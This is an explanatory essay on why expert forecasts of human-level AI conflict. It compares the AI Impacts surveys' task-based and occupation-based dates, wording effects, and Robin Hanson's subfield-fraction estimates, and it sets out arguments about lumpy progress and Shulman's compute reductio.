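# Reconciling inconsistent expert answers about AI timelines: aggregate and case-based forecasting

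## What experts are asked about AI timelines, and how their answers conflict

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability, usually the ability to do everything, or nearly everything, that people can do. There is no established method for making these forecasts. One common approach is to ask the people who build AI systems. Since about 2012, several groups have polled AI researchers, in surveys that grew from dozens of respondents to thousands.

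The dates experts give depend a great deal on how the question is worded. Researchers who give a date for AI as a whole have tended to say a few decades. In 2012 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, began asking AI experts he met how far their own speciality had come in the last twenty years, compared with how far it had to go to match human ability. Many named fractions so small that covering the remaining distance at the same pace would take a century or several. Hanson argues that judgements of this kind deserve more trust than a date for the whole field. Other forecasters prefer the date for the whole field, and some trust neither.

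The *direct question* is "When will human-level AI arrive?" Experts usually give an *aggregate answer*, a date for AI as a whole based on their general picture of the field. The *fraction question* is "How much of the way to human-level ability has your subfield come in the last twenty years?" Experts respond to this with a *case-based answer*, a judgement about particular problems they have worked on, from which somebody then calculates a date. The word "aggregate" comes from Hanson's phrase "aggregate sort of theories"; "case-based" is a label chosen here for convenience.

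"Aggregate" is easy to misunderstand here, because survey papers use "aggregate forecast" for the average of many people's forecasts, which is better called a *pooled forecast*. One person can give an aggregate answer, and pollsters can pool case-based answers as easily as any others.

If a subfield has covered a fraction *f* of the distance to human level in *T* years, and the pace holds, the whole distance takes *T*/*f* years, of which *T*/*f* − *T* remain. A subfield that has covered 10% of the distance in 20 years has 180 years to go, and one that has covered 5% in the same time has 380. The calculation assumes that progress continues at its average pace so far and that human-level AI arrives when the typical subfield reaches human level, and both assumptions can be challenged.

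### A date for the field, a fraction for the subfield

By the mid-2010s, experts asked directly about AI timelines gave fairly stable answers. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median estimate of a 50% chance by 2040–2050, and a 90% chance by 2075, of a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The groups polled, in 2012 and 2013, were small. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI led by Katja Grace, lists among them 43 people from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI (median 2048), 29 leading AI researchers (median 2040), and 26 members of a Greek AI association (median 2050).

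In the early summer of 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues ran a larger poll, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. They also set a stricter standard, defining *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) as the point at which unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The pooled forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years, or by about 2061, and a 10% chance within nine years. Toby Walsh used a nearly identical question in a 2017 poll and got medians of 2061 from AI experts and 2065 from roboticists.

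Hanson's numbers look nothing like these. According to AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), the researchers he asked, in various social settings, generally thought their subfields had moved less than ten percent of the way to human level in two decades. His own estimate, for the probability-related areas he knew best, was 5 to 10%. By 2017 he had asked about fifteen people, in subfields that ranged from analogical reasoning to robotic grasping. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (2020), by Asya Bergal, turns their fractions into dates. The median comes to 372 years from 2020, which is the year 2392. (An answer of 5% given in 2012 produces exactly this figure: 400 years in all, less the twenty already past and the eight between 2012 and 2020.)

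Answers from fifteen acquaintances are weak evidence about a whole profession, so it matters that the 2016 survey also contained a fraction question. Respondents named the research area they had worked in longest and how long they had worked there. They then considered where the area was when they started (A), where it was at the time of the survey (B), and where it would need to be for software to have roughly human-level abilities at the tasks studied in the area (C), and estimated what fraction of the distance from A to C the area had covered. Bergal used 107 of the 111 answers, dropping those that put the area at or past human level already. To estimate the years remaining from 2020, she divided each person's years in the area by the fraction, then subtracted the years worked and another four for the time since the survey.

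The median from the fraction answers was 36 years, or 2056. Among respondents who directly gave a date for a 50% chance of HLMI, the median was 40 years from 2016, which is also 2056. (The better-known 45-year figure comes from pooling respondents' whole probability curves.) So the direct and fraction answers agree at the median in the one large sample for which anyone has done this calculation.

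It reappears when respondents are sorted by experience. Hanson had suggested to AI Impacts that his sample differed from theirs because he had spoken only to people with at least twenty years in their field. Bergal split the 2016 answers accordingly.

| Respondents | Number | Median implied years from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's experts (20+ years in subfield) | about 15 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, all usable answers | 107 | 36 |
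| 2016 survey, under 10 years in subfield | 69 | 24 |
| 2016 survey, 10 years or more | 38 | 86 |
| 2016 survey, 20 years or more | 8 | 142 |

Eight people are too small a sample to be strong evidence, though the figure for 38 people points the same way. AI Impacts suggests that newcomers may overrate the progress they have seen, or that most of the progress may be recent, so veterans average it over many slow years. Consistent with the second explanation, 67 percent of the 2016 respondents said that progress in their subfield had sped up. If that acceleration lasts, all of these extrapolations give timelines that are too long.

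The difference between newcomers and veterans may simply come from the arithmetic. A researcher five years into a subfield who reports 15% of the distance covered has 28 years to go at that pace, while one who is twenty years in and reports 12% has 147. These cases are invented, but they are close to the medians in the table once four years are added to count from 2016. The whole difference would therefore appear if newcomers and veterans named similar fractions. Real acceleration would produce similar fractions, but so would people choosing a modest-sounding percentage whatever period they have in mind, and we cannot tell these explanations apart from the medians alone.

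The direct answers do not split by experience in this way. Grace and colleagues found that seniority, measured in years since the start of a PhD, did not predict HLMI dates. Together with the table, this suggests that senior researchers give much the same direct dates as everyone else, while their fractions imply the twenty-second century. The comparison is rough because years since starting a PhD and years in a subfield are different measures. If Hanson's conflict is real, it occurs mostly among veterans, who were a small minority in the 2016 survey, where the median career was six years.

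Two other features make the agreement at 2056 less impressive. First, many respondents named "machine learning" or "deep learning" as their subfield, and estimating how far machine learning has come is close to giving an aggregate answer. Second, Bergal's median for these broad answers was 32 years, against 44 for narrow ones such as robotics or natural language processing. She remarks that this order is odd, because human-level machine learning in general should bring human-level performance in its parts. She also counts 69 broad and 70 narrow answers, a total of 139, but only 107 answers were usable, so either the groups overlap or a count is wrong.

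The two questions also set different standards. The fraction question asked about roughly human-level ability at the tasks of one area, while HLMI requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A researcher with consistent views should normally expect the typical subfield to reach its target before HLMI arrives, perhaps much earlier. Because the targets are so different, there may be some disagreement between the answers even though their medians fall in the same year.

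### Every task, every occupation

The best-documented conflict is between two versions of a question about AI as a whole. In 2016, Grace and colleagues asked most participants about HLMI and a subset about *full automation of labor* (FAOL), the point at which, for every occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. In the pooled forecast, the chance of FAOL reached 50% in 122 years, compared with 45 years for HLMI.

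FAOL should not be able to come later than HLMI. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, or one large and complicated task, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. On the natural reading, HLMI therefore implies FAOL. FAOL is if anything slightly easier to reach, because it requires only that the machines *could be built*. If FAOL comes no later than HLMI in every possible future, the probability of FAOL by any given year must be at least as high as the probability of HLMI by that year. The 50% date for FAOL should therefore be no later than the one for HLMI, but in the survey answers it is 77 years later.

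The conflict also appears when respondents are asked about single jobs instead of "all occupations". In the 2016 survey, respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave a median of 30 years until HLMI and 109 years until the AI researcher's job is automated. For those educated in North America, the medians were 74 and 124 years. HLMI would outperform people at every task, including AI research, yet both groups expected the AI researcher's job to be automated decades after HLMI arrived.

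AI Impacts has repeated the survey three times with nearly the same questions. AI Impacts (2023) ran the 2022 round between June and August, again surveying authors from the two machine-learning conferences, and got 738 respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the autumn 2023 round, which widened the population to six publication venues and had 2,778 respondents. The researchers told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both the HLMI and FAOL questions. The gap still reappeared, with a pooled 50% date of 2047 for HLMI (1,714 respondents) and 2116 for FAOL (774 respondents).

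A fourth round went out in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Invitations went to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the same six venues in 2023. Of the 2,052 who replied, 1,580 remained after those invited by mistake were removed. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a summary by the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, the 50% date for HLMI had moved earlier, to 2042, and the date for automating all occupations to 2098.

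| Survey | Respondents | HLMI, 50% date | FAOL, 50% date | Gap in years | FAOL wait ÷ HLMI wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 | 4.1 |

(The respondent counts are for each survey as a whole. The last column divides the years from the survey to FAOL by the years from the survey to HLMI. AI Impacts first published the 2022 HLMI date as 2059 and revised it slightly after cleaning the data.)

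Measured in years, the gap has shrunk since 2022, and in 2024 it fell below sixty for the first time, but as a ratio it has grown in every round. Both dates are moving closer, with the HLMI date moving proportionally faster. In the 2024 survey, researchers who answered about occupations predicted a wait four times as long as those who answered about tasks. Portfolio reports the organisers' view that the sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to at the venues the survey draws on. The answers were also more than eighteen months old when they came out.

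Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the gap in the 2023 figures. Their candidate explanations range from an incidental difference in instructions to different interpretations of the word "occupation". The design of the questions also bears on Hanson's argument. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents gave dates for four particular ones (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and named a job they expected to be among the last to go. The HLMI question had no such preliminaries. The FAOL answers are therefore a little like case-based answers, because respondents had just been thinking about particular cases, and they are also later, as case-based answers are.

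Most of the public has heard only the HLMI date. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a 2024 reanalysis by Tom Adamczewski, found evidence that writers report the HLMI numbers far more widely than the FAOL ones, and proposed combining both into a single estimate. A LessWrong post, *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, gives the combined date as 2073. That date uses all the answers, but it is 26 years later than the pooled HLMI forecast and 43 years earlier than the pooled FAOL forecast.

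### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

A third conflict is a *framing effect*, psychologists' term for when people change their answers because of a question's wording or format, even though the thing being asked about stays the same. In these surveys, a very clear one appears in how respondents state their uncertainty.

A person's forecast of when an event will happen can be drawn as a curve showing, for each future year, the probability that the event will have happened by then. A pollster can ask for points on that curve in two ways. In the *fixed-probabilities* wording, respondents get three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supply the year for each. In the *fixed-years* wording, they get three dates (usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead in the 2023 survey) and supply the probability for each. Grace and colleagues gave each wording to half of their respondents, fitted a smooth curve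 (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, and averaged the curves, weighting the two wordings equally.

In 2023, the pooled forecast from people who supplied years put even odds of HLMI 17 years away, while the one from people who supplied probabilities put them 34 years away. A single person could not coherently hold both views. Someone who expects even odds within 17 years has to put the chance within 20 years at 50% or more, but the second group's pooled forecast was still below 50% at 20 years.

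In 2016 Grace and colleagues saw this wording effect in every prediction question they asked and in their pilot studies. Their regression of HLMI dates on personal characteristics has a coefficient of −0.34 for the fixed-probabilities wording, on a logarithmic scale, or roughly 29% fewer years. The estimate is imprecise (p = 0.04), and comparing it with the factor of two in 2023 mixes two methods, but there is no sign that the effect has weakened. The organisers average the answers to the two wordings because the forecasting literature gives no clear guidance on which produces more accurate predictions. A headline such as "HLMI by 2047" therefore falls between the answers of two groups, neither of which gave that date.

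*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists framing effects among the known limitations of expert surveys. A change of format that carries no information about AI can halve or double the predicted wait for HLMI, so a disagreement between a date thirty years off and one sixty years off could come from formatting alone. The factor of four between HLMI and FAOL is harder to attribute to formatting. The factor of ten between Hanson's sample and the 2016 survey is harder still, though the difference in experience can explain a good part of it.

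### Different people, different questions

The data mostly show that groups of AI researchers who received different questions gave inconsistent answers. This is a weaker finding than that individual researchers contradict themselves.

To avoid confusing people, Grace and colleagues kept each participant in the 2023 survey on one question format throughout, so nobody answered in both. That year 1,714 people answered about HLMI and 774 about FAOL. Together they number fewer than the 2,778 who took part, which is consistent with two separate groups. Hanson's fifteen experts and the hundreds who answered the direct question in the large surveys came from different samples.

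Random assignment allows a limited inference about individuals. Views are *coherent* if their probabilities can all be true together under the rules of probability. If every researcher held coherent views and understood the questions in the same way, two random groups would produce pooled dates that fit together, apart from sampling error. A gap of 56 to 104 years, in the same direction in four surveys, is too large and consistent to be sampling error. So at least some researchers either hold incoherent views or take "every task" and "every occupation" to mean different things. A few extreme answers cannot fully explain the gap, because in 2016 the median reply for a 50% chance of FAOL was 100 years, against 40 for HLMI.

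Nobody can tell from such data which researchers are inconsistent, how many there are, or what they would do if they saw both of their answers. Someone who said 2040 for HLMI might also have said 2040 for FAOL. With Hanson's sample, even the group-level inference fails because there was no randomisation. His respondents may have been more pessimistic people who would have given late dates to the direct question too.

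Zhang and colleagues' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that recontacted respondents from 2016 and matched 49 of them across the two rounds. But the definition had changed. The 2019 survey used *human-level* machine intelligence, the ability of machines collectively to perform almost all economically relevant tasks, which is a lower bar than every task. AI Impacts warns that, because of the rewording, much of the 2019 data is not directly comparable with the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Respondents may also have changed their dates because they learned something in the intervening three years.

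A survey can feasibly ask one person the same thing twice. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, everyone who completed the 2023 survey answered two differently worded questions about outcomes as bad as human extinction. The answers were fairly steady, with a median chance of 5% for three of the four wordings and 10% for the fourth. So wording does not greatly change all of these researchers' answers, and the swings in their timelines are not just what any survey on a strange subject would produce.

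Testing the conflict at the centre of Hanson's argument requires comparing a researcher's direct answer with the same researcher's fraction answer. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) accompanies a public, anonymised set of responses, which lets anyone compare a single participant's answers, but only to the questions that participant received. The 2016 survey comes closest to providing the comparison needed. Grace and colleagues wrote three sets of questions about the arrival of HLMI (one direct, one about occupations, and one about recent progress from which to extrapolate) and gave each respondent a random selection from the questionnaire. They do not say whether anyone received both the direct set and the recent-progress set. Bergal's comparison, in which the two methods agree on 2056, uses medians rather than paired individual answers, so it cannot show whether each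 researcher was consistent or their inconsistencies balanced out.

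## The case for trusting experts on their own problems

Hanson accepts that AI researchers answer inconsistently and asks which of their answers to believe. He published his data in *AI Progress Estimate*, an August 2012 blog post to which he kept adding respondents until 2017. His reasoning appears most fully in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview. He says only that the fraction question deserves "somewhat more" belief than the direct one, a milder claim than his numbers suggest.

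He grants that most researchers, asked directly, say 40 or 50 years. To check whether such a number means anything, he would ask the question another way and see if the answer holds. He cites a survey in which, as he recalled in the interview, people gave dates about twice as far off for losing their jobs as for computers being able to do nearly everything. He misremembered two details, and the correct details support his case more strongly. The 2016 respondents expected to wait 2.7 times as long for FAOL as for HLMI. They were also forecasting when machines *could* do every occupation, so slow adoption cannot explain their later dates.

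An inconsistency shows only that at least one of the answers is wrong. To decide which, Hanson uses construal-level theory, a psychological theory of how people think about near and distant things. In *far mode*, people think abstractly about wholes, and according to Hanson they trust simple theories with simple predictions and neglect messy details. In *near mode*, they think about a particular thing and see its difficulties. Hanson gives the example of someone who is sure they will someday have a happy marriage but has no idea whether their current relationship will last through next week, even though a happy marriage is made up of such weeks. A question about AI in general is a far-mode question, and Hanson thinks people answer it from "very aggregate sort of theories". His argument therefore works only if near-mode judgements are more accurate as well as more detailed, which experiments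 would have to establish.

Researchers who have spent twenty years on one problem know what they have failed to solve. Hanson says they can look at AlphaGo, the program that beat leading players of the board game Go, and list the simplifying assumptions that made the problem easier. People without this experience are tempted to conclude that a machine that reaches human level in one task must be close to human level in all of them. Researchers in the 1960s reasoned this way about chess.

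Hanson's 2012 post gives the example of a system that wrote sentences describing short videos, the demonstration that most impressed him at that year's conference on uncertainty in AI (UAI). Human judges rated 26.7% of its sentences as true and 7.9% as describing something salient in the video. Hanson thought this was "actually pretty impressive" given the difficulty of the problem, but he also thought the field had a long way to go. Someone who saw only the system's best few sentences could easily have missed how much work remained.

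The last step is to project from what the veterans know. Hanson says past experience is relevant only while the kinds of problems, tools, people and incentives stay similar. If a new tool lets researchers go around the obstacles that held them up for twenty years, a precise memory of those obstacles is much less useful.

Hanson calls his projection an *outside view*, a forecast from how similar past cases went. Although his respondents know their own problems intimately, he uses that knowledge only to measure how fast the work has gone. He doesn't ask them how they expect to finish it, which would call for an *inside view*, a forecast from the details of the case at hand. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, suggests that asking researchers directly when AI will arrive invites the inside view. People tend to badly underestimate how long their own projects will take,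 and researchers who give a date for AI may be making the same mistake.

### Fourteen names and a few conference-goers

Hanson began with his own answer. He had worked on AI from 1985 to 1993, at Lockheed and then at NASA's Ames centre, and he returned to the field's researchers in 2012 to present a paper at UAI. He had noticed no acceleration over the twenty years covered by his estimate of 5 to 10%. Over thirty years he even saw a slowdown, because Judea Pearl's 1988 book had been such a big advance. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed with him.

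Over the next five years he put the question to people he met at other events, including the Singularity Summit, a conference on artificial general intelligence, a government-funded workshop on social computing and several closed meetings. In 2013 he added a rule that respondents should judge their field as people conceived it twenty years earlier, so that they couldn't redraw its boundaries in hindsight around whatever had gone well.

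| Year | Person | Subfield | Distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Hanson and a few UAI attendees | Probability-related AI | 5–10% | None noticeable |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None noticeable |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None noticeable |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Less than 1% | Not recorded |
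| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | Not recorded |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level at the start | Not recorded |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Less than 1% | Faster |
| 2014 | Peter Norvig | Language and search | No figure | Not recorded |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early vision in humans | 5% | Slower |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower |
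| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | Not recorded |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster in the last 2–3 years only |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Constraint satisfaction | At human level at the start, now beyond it | Not recorded |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster in the last 5 years |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster in the last 5 years only |
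| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Human-understandable explanation | Less than 0.5% | Not recorded |

The median answer is 5%, with or without the two answers that put a subfield past human level from the start. Both concern constraint satisfaction, the problem of finding values that meet many conditions at once, such as when making a timetable without clashes. Norvig's reply doesn't fit the scale either. He told Hanson that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years, that systems for answering deeper questions still had far to go, and that search engines had far surpassed people at recalling relevant pages.

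These exceptions barely weaken Hanson's argument. If machines were already better than people at constraint problems in the 1990s, and human-level AI did not follow, then human level in one subfield is a poor sign of human level in general. But the exceptions do raise doubt about the scale, because specialists in neighbouring areas did not mean the same thing by "human level". Rossi said her field, constraint reasoning, had covered 10% of the distance to human level and was slowing down, while Faltings and Kautz thought a closely related field had reached human level decades before. Perhaps Rossi had a broader ability in mind.

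The bigger difficulty is in the last column, where three entries report no change in pace, two a slowdown and four an acceleration. The three most recent of these nine, from 2015 and 2016, all report acceleration within the previous two to five years, which puts its start between 2011 and 2013. (The summary at the top of the AI Impacts page on the survey still says only one respondent observed acceleration. That was correct when the page first appeared in December 2014, but later rows of its own table contradict it.) Under Hanson's own condition about a similar regime, this evidence should make a forecaster hesitate, because a twenty-year average would mostly describe the period before the change.

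The way Hanson found his respondents also limits what we can conclude from their answers. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, gives "people Robin Hanson happened to ask about AI progress" as an example of a sample without objective selection criteria. Grace notes that he may have happened to ask people in slow subfields or researchers who are hard to impress. He also asked in conversation, and the answers agree with his own published estimate, so he may have prompted people to be modest or to agree with him. Two of the entries hardly answer the question, because Meese studies vision in humans and Boden's 5% was for no particular subfield, which makes it closer to an aggregate answer.

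His rule that fields be defined as people conceived them twenty years ago stops respondents from redrawing a field around its successes, but it may also introduce a bias in the opposite direction. If researchers develop an ability that nobody had thought of as a field in 1992, no respondent will count it.

### What a fraction implies

At a constant pace, a subfield that covered a fraction *f* of the distance in Hanson's 20-year period would need another 20(1 − *f*)/*f* years to cover the rest.

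| Distance covered in 20 years | Years remaining at the same pace |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3,980 |
| 1% | 1,980 |
| 5% | 380 |
| 10% | 180 |
| 20% | 80 |
| 33⅓% | 40 |

Hanson concluded in 2012 that, at current rates of progress, there was probably at least a century to go, and perhaps many centuries. A fraction below one sixth (about 17%) gives more than a century, and only Cardie named a figure above that for a field still short of human level. The typical respondent would have had to name one third to match a direct answer of 40 years.

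The result is very sensitive to small changes in the range where most of the answers fall. An expert who wavers between 5% and 10% may think the difference is small, but it changes the date by 200 years. This kind of error makes an exact date such as 2392 unreliable, but Hanson's conclusion of "at least a century" can tolerate it, since a respondent who said 5% would have to be wrong by more than a factor of three to bring the remaining time below a hundred years.

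Whether the pace stays constant matters more. Forecasters who look at the growth of computing power and investment reject this assumption outright. Grace suggests that some of Hanson's respondents may also expect steady exponential growth but not think of it as "acceleration". Suppose a subfield stands at 5% and the fraction doubles every ten years. It would pass 10%, 20%, 40% and 80% in successive decades and reach human level in about 43 years, where the constant-rate calculation gives 380. A researcher who expected this could say "5%, no acceleration" and "about forty years" without contradiction. Hanson recorded only short summaries of the answers, so there's no way to rule this out.

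### Why an early surprise is unlikely

A long average wait does not by itself make an early arrival improbable. Hanson says his critics mostly care about this chance of a surprise, even if they agree that the mean or median is far off. His answer depends on *lumpiness*, the extent to which progress comes in a few large jumps instead of many small steps.

In the interview Hanson compares two extreme cases in which human-level AI is, on average, two centuries away. If it arrives in a single jump that could come at any time, the chance is 1 in 200 every year, including next year. He thinks half a percent a year is high enough to justify doing something now. If progress is smooth, the work takes about two hundred years, perhaps 10% more or less, and the chance of it arriving next year is practically zero.

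A simple model covers the cases between these extremes. Suppose the remaining work consists of some number of equally hard breakthroughs that must happen in order and together take 200 years on average. Once a breakthrough's turn comes, it has a constant chance of arriving each year.

| Breakthroughs remaining | Chance of finishing within 20 years | Chance of finishing within 50 years | Standard deviation |
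|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 22% | 200 years |
| 2 | 1.8% | 9% | 141 years |
| 5 | 0.02% | 0.9% | 89 years |
| 100 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 20 years |

Hanson's "10% less or 10% more" corresponds to about a hundred equal steps. But the chance of finishing within twenty years falls so steeply as steps are added that it is already negligible with five. Hanson can therefore be quite wrong about how smooth progress is and still be right to dismiss an early surprise.

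The model assumes, however, that we know the average is 200 years. If the true figure might be 40, an early arrival would not be surprising, however smooth the progress. Hanson accepts that people who have no idea how close they are should still treat the moment of arrival as fairly random, but he says that those who know they are only halfway can put the odds for the next five years much lower than a constant yearly chance would imply. He thinks AI is in the second situation, because experienced researchers can tell that they are not almost there. He therefore relies on the fraction answers both to estimate the length of the wait and to justify confidence that the end is not near.

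Hanson bases his claim of low lumpiness mainly on the history of innovation. He wrote in March 2018 that most of the value in innovation usually comes from many small advances, and that this had also been true of computer science and AI so far. In the interview, he mentions that the largest jumps in the speed or energy efficiency of the best locomotives since about 1800 make up only a small part of the total improvement. Large insights also tend to need many small complementary ones before they work, which makes overall progress smoother.

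His other measure is citations, on the assumption that bigger advances attract more of them. If one divides each paper's citations by the average for its discipline and year, the distributions for most disciplines fall on the same curve, so the share of papers that count as very large advances looks much the same across them. Hanson proposed a test of his own view based on this, saying he would have reason to change his mind if recent machine-learning papers showed unusually lumpy citations. Within days he added that citations might track only the rank of an advance within its field, in which case every field would produce the same curve even if some had much larger jumps than others. He thought this unlikely, but it would make the test useless.

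AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* offers some independent support (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with broadly human abilities). AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress it equals. It finds no convincing argument that a large jump is more likely in AI than in technologies in general, where the base rate is extremely low, but it considers the question open.

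The usual counterexample in these debates was AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that was built without human knowledge of Go and played better. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who had debated lumpiness with Hanson ten years earlier, took it as strong evidence for sudden progress. Hanson agreed that the gain was big but replied that one big earthquake shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how earthquakes vary in size. He said two big lumps in a row would be stronger evidence.

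### Many tools, few general ones

Hanson also expects small steps because of the nature of intelligence itself. He told AI Impacts that in schools, jobs and firms, most of the value of what people know lies in many specific tools, and relatively little in the most general ones. If intelligence is like this too, researchers have many modest discoveries left to make. Someone who expects a sudden leap has to believe that intelligence is fundamentally simple, with a few large pieces that nobody has found yet.

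Hanson illustrates the point with a computer program of 100,000 lines that spends 90% of its running time in 100 of them. In a brain, where everything runs in parallel, those 100 lines would fill 90% of the volume. A scientist could understand nearly all of the tissue and still know little of the program, because the other 99,900 lines handle rare but important situations. Applying the same idea to hardware, Hanson argued in 2019 that computers had passed a cockroach's processing power long ago and a mouse's some time ago, but that no machine could do everything either animal does.

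He names evidence that would shift his view. As a researcher, he noticed that papers presented their systems through architecture diagrams, when the good systems seemed to be good because someone had put in a lot of work. Experimenters could vary architecture and effort separately and measure the effect of each. If a better architecture improves performance by 10%, it makes little difference to when human-level AI arrives, but if it improves performance by a factor of 10 or 100, one discovery could put a team far ahead. A large structural difference between human and chimpanzee brains would also be evidence against his view.

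His own account of that last subject can be used both for and against his position. He follows the view that humans took off because they could accumulate culture, which required only modest improvements in abilities such as watching, imitating and controlling sounds. This fits his belief in many small tools, but it also means that small improvements, once they together crossed a threshold, led to a sudden and enormous change in what a species could do. A reader of his 2018 post similarly objected that the many small advances behind the first nuclear bomb had added nothing to the explosive yield until all of them together produced 22 kilotons.

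So steady research can produce an abrupt result if the result needs all the parts at once. Hanson can still reply that specialists would notice how many parts were missing, which is roughly what he asks them to estimate. That reply works as long as they know what the parts are.

In the interview he also argues from history, counting earlier booms of interest in AI in the 1930s, the 1960s and 1970s, and the 1990s. He says that in each of them people pointed to demonstrations as their main evidence, and he accepts that the demonstrations were impressive. He wants anyone who says that this time is different to compare how impressed people are now with how impressed they were before. He would also ask how often insiders who claim to see radical potential in their own field have turned out to be right.

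### Hanson's current forecast

In 2019 Hanson still thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several. Bergal and Robert Long interviewed him, and Bergal (2019) thinks his longer timelines explain a lot of his disagreement with people who work on AI risk about how much attention the subject should get.

His latest explicit date appears to be in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, a reply to a magazine questionnaire from the period when the text generator GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news. The editors asked for the year by which he was 50% confident that a machine would match or exceed most humans in every intellectual domain. He said roughly 2150, with wide uncertainty. He added that he was "pretty sure" it would not happen within thirty years and would be happy to bet on it. He does not seem to have published a newer date in 2025 or 2026,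 so it is unclear whether the systems of those years have changed his mind.

He repeats much of his earlier reasoning in that reply. He recalls that in 1983, as a 25-year-old physics student, he read about dramatic new AI demonstrations, concluded that machines must be close to surpassing people at most thinking, and left for Silicon Valley. He was wrong, and he says that comparable demonstrations have appeared in every decade since 1950. He thinks people misjudge how far machines are from human ability because their own minds feel simple to them.

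However, Hanson now measures progress by how income is divided in the world economy, rather than by asking experts what fraction of the distance they have covered. Far more income goes to human workers than to machines, more to machines than to computers, and far more to computers than to AI, whose share has long been very low and has risen very slowly. He had already moved in this direction by 2019, when he told AI Impacts about his work on ratings of how automated some 800 kinds of American job were. About 25 mostly mundane variables predicted half of the variation between jobs, and this had hardly changed in twenty years. He proposed to keep watching such data for a break in the trend. Payments to AI are easier to check than an expert's sense of distance, but they can rise only after AI systems have become useful and firms have adopted them, so they would give a late warning.

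Hanson's date of 2150 is also much earlier than his survey implies. A wait of about 130 years corresponds to covering 13% of the distance in twenty years, more than the 5 to 10% he estimated in 2012, and his respondents' median answer implies 2392. Part of the difference may be that the fraction question ignores one route to human-level AI. Hanson thinks brain emulations, computer models that copy human brains, are a bit more likely than systems like GPT-3 to reach human level first. Emulation could succeed even if researchers in analogical reasoning or robotic grasping never solved their problems, so his date for human-level AI of any kind can be earlier than the one he would calculate from their answers.

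## The case for forecasting AI as a whole

Experts who report on their own subfield describe its results and leave out the resources the whole field used to get them. Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-run future of AI, objected to Hanson's method because of this omission. Mark Xu wrote up the argument from interviews with Shulman when GPT-3 was the frontier model. They ask how much computing power researchers would have by the time Hanson's extrapolation reached human-level AI.

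The argument accepts the premise of a constant-rate forecast and derives something absurd from it. The premise is that the coming centuries will resemble the last twenty years, when the computing power available for AI research grew about a thousandfold. To be cautious, Shulman and Xu ignore the surge in spending on large models and project only two slower trends. The price of computation falls by a factor of ten every 7.7 years, and the world economy grows by 3.5% a year, so a project with a fixed share of the economy can spend more. Over 372 years, the median wait in Hanson's sample, falling prices multiply the available computation by about 10⁴⁸ and economic growth multiplies it by another 10⁵. Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ arithmetic operations, so the largest training run at the end of the wait would use about 10⁷⁶.

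This is physically impossible on Earth. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, a limit known as Landauer's principle. Earth has received about 2.5 × 10³⁴ joules of sunlight in 4.5 billion years, enough for roughly 10⁵⁵ erasures. Evolution also produced human intelligence with far fewer than 10⁷⁶ operations. Ajeya Cotra's biological-anchors model estimates the computation needed for advanced AI from what nature used. Its estimates run from 10²⁴ to 10⁵², according to a review of timeline models by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

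The reductio shows that the trends behind Hanson's extrapolation cannot all continue for four centuries, but this does not by itself show that human-level AI will come sooner. If computing power stopped growing, progress might slow, and Hanson's date would move later. Shulman and Xu also need the premise that a much smaller amount of computation, perhaps the amount evolution used, would be enough. A critic can reject that premise and say that unlimited computing power would be useless without the right ideas.

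Hanson cannot easily make this reply. He has suggested that better algorithms depend on better hardware, because researchers can explore many ideas only once computers are fast enough. He has also restated his own estimate of centuries in terms of economic growth, counting three centuries as about twenty doublings of the world economy. He wrote that if the economy doubled every month, the last ten of those doublings would take ten months. So he treats the distance to human-level AI as an amount of growth in resources, which is the interpretation the reductio is meant to refute.

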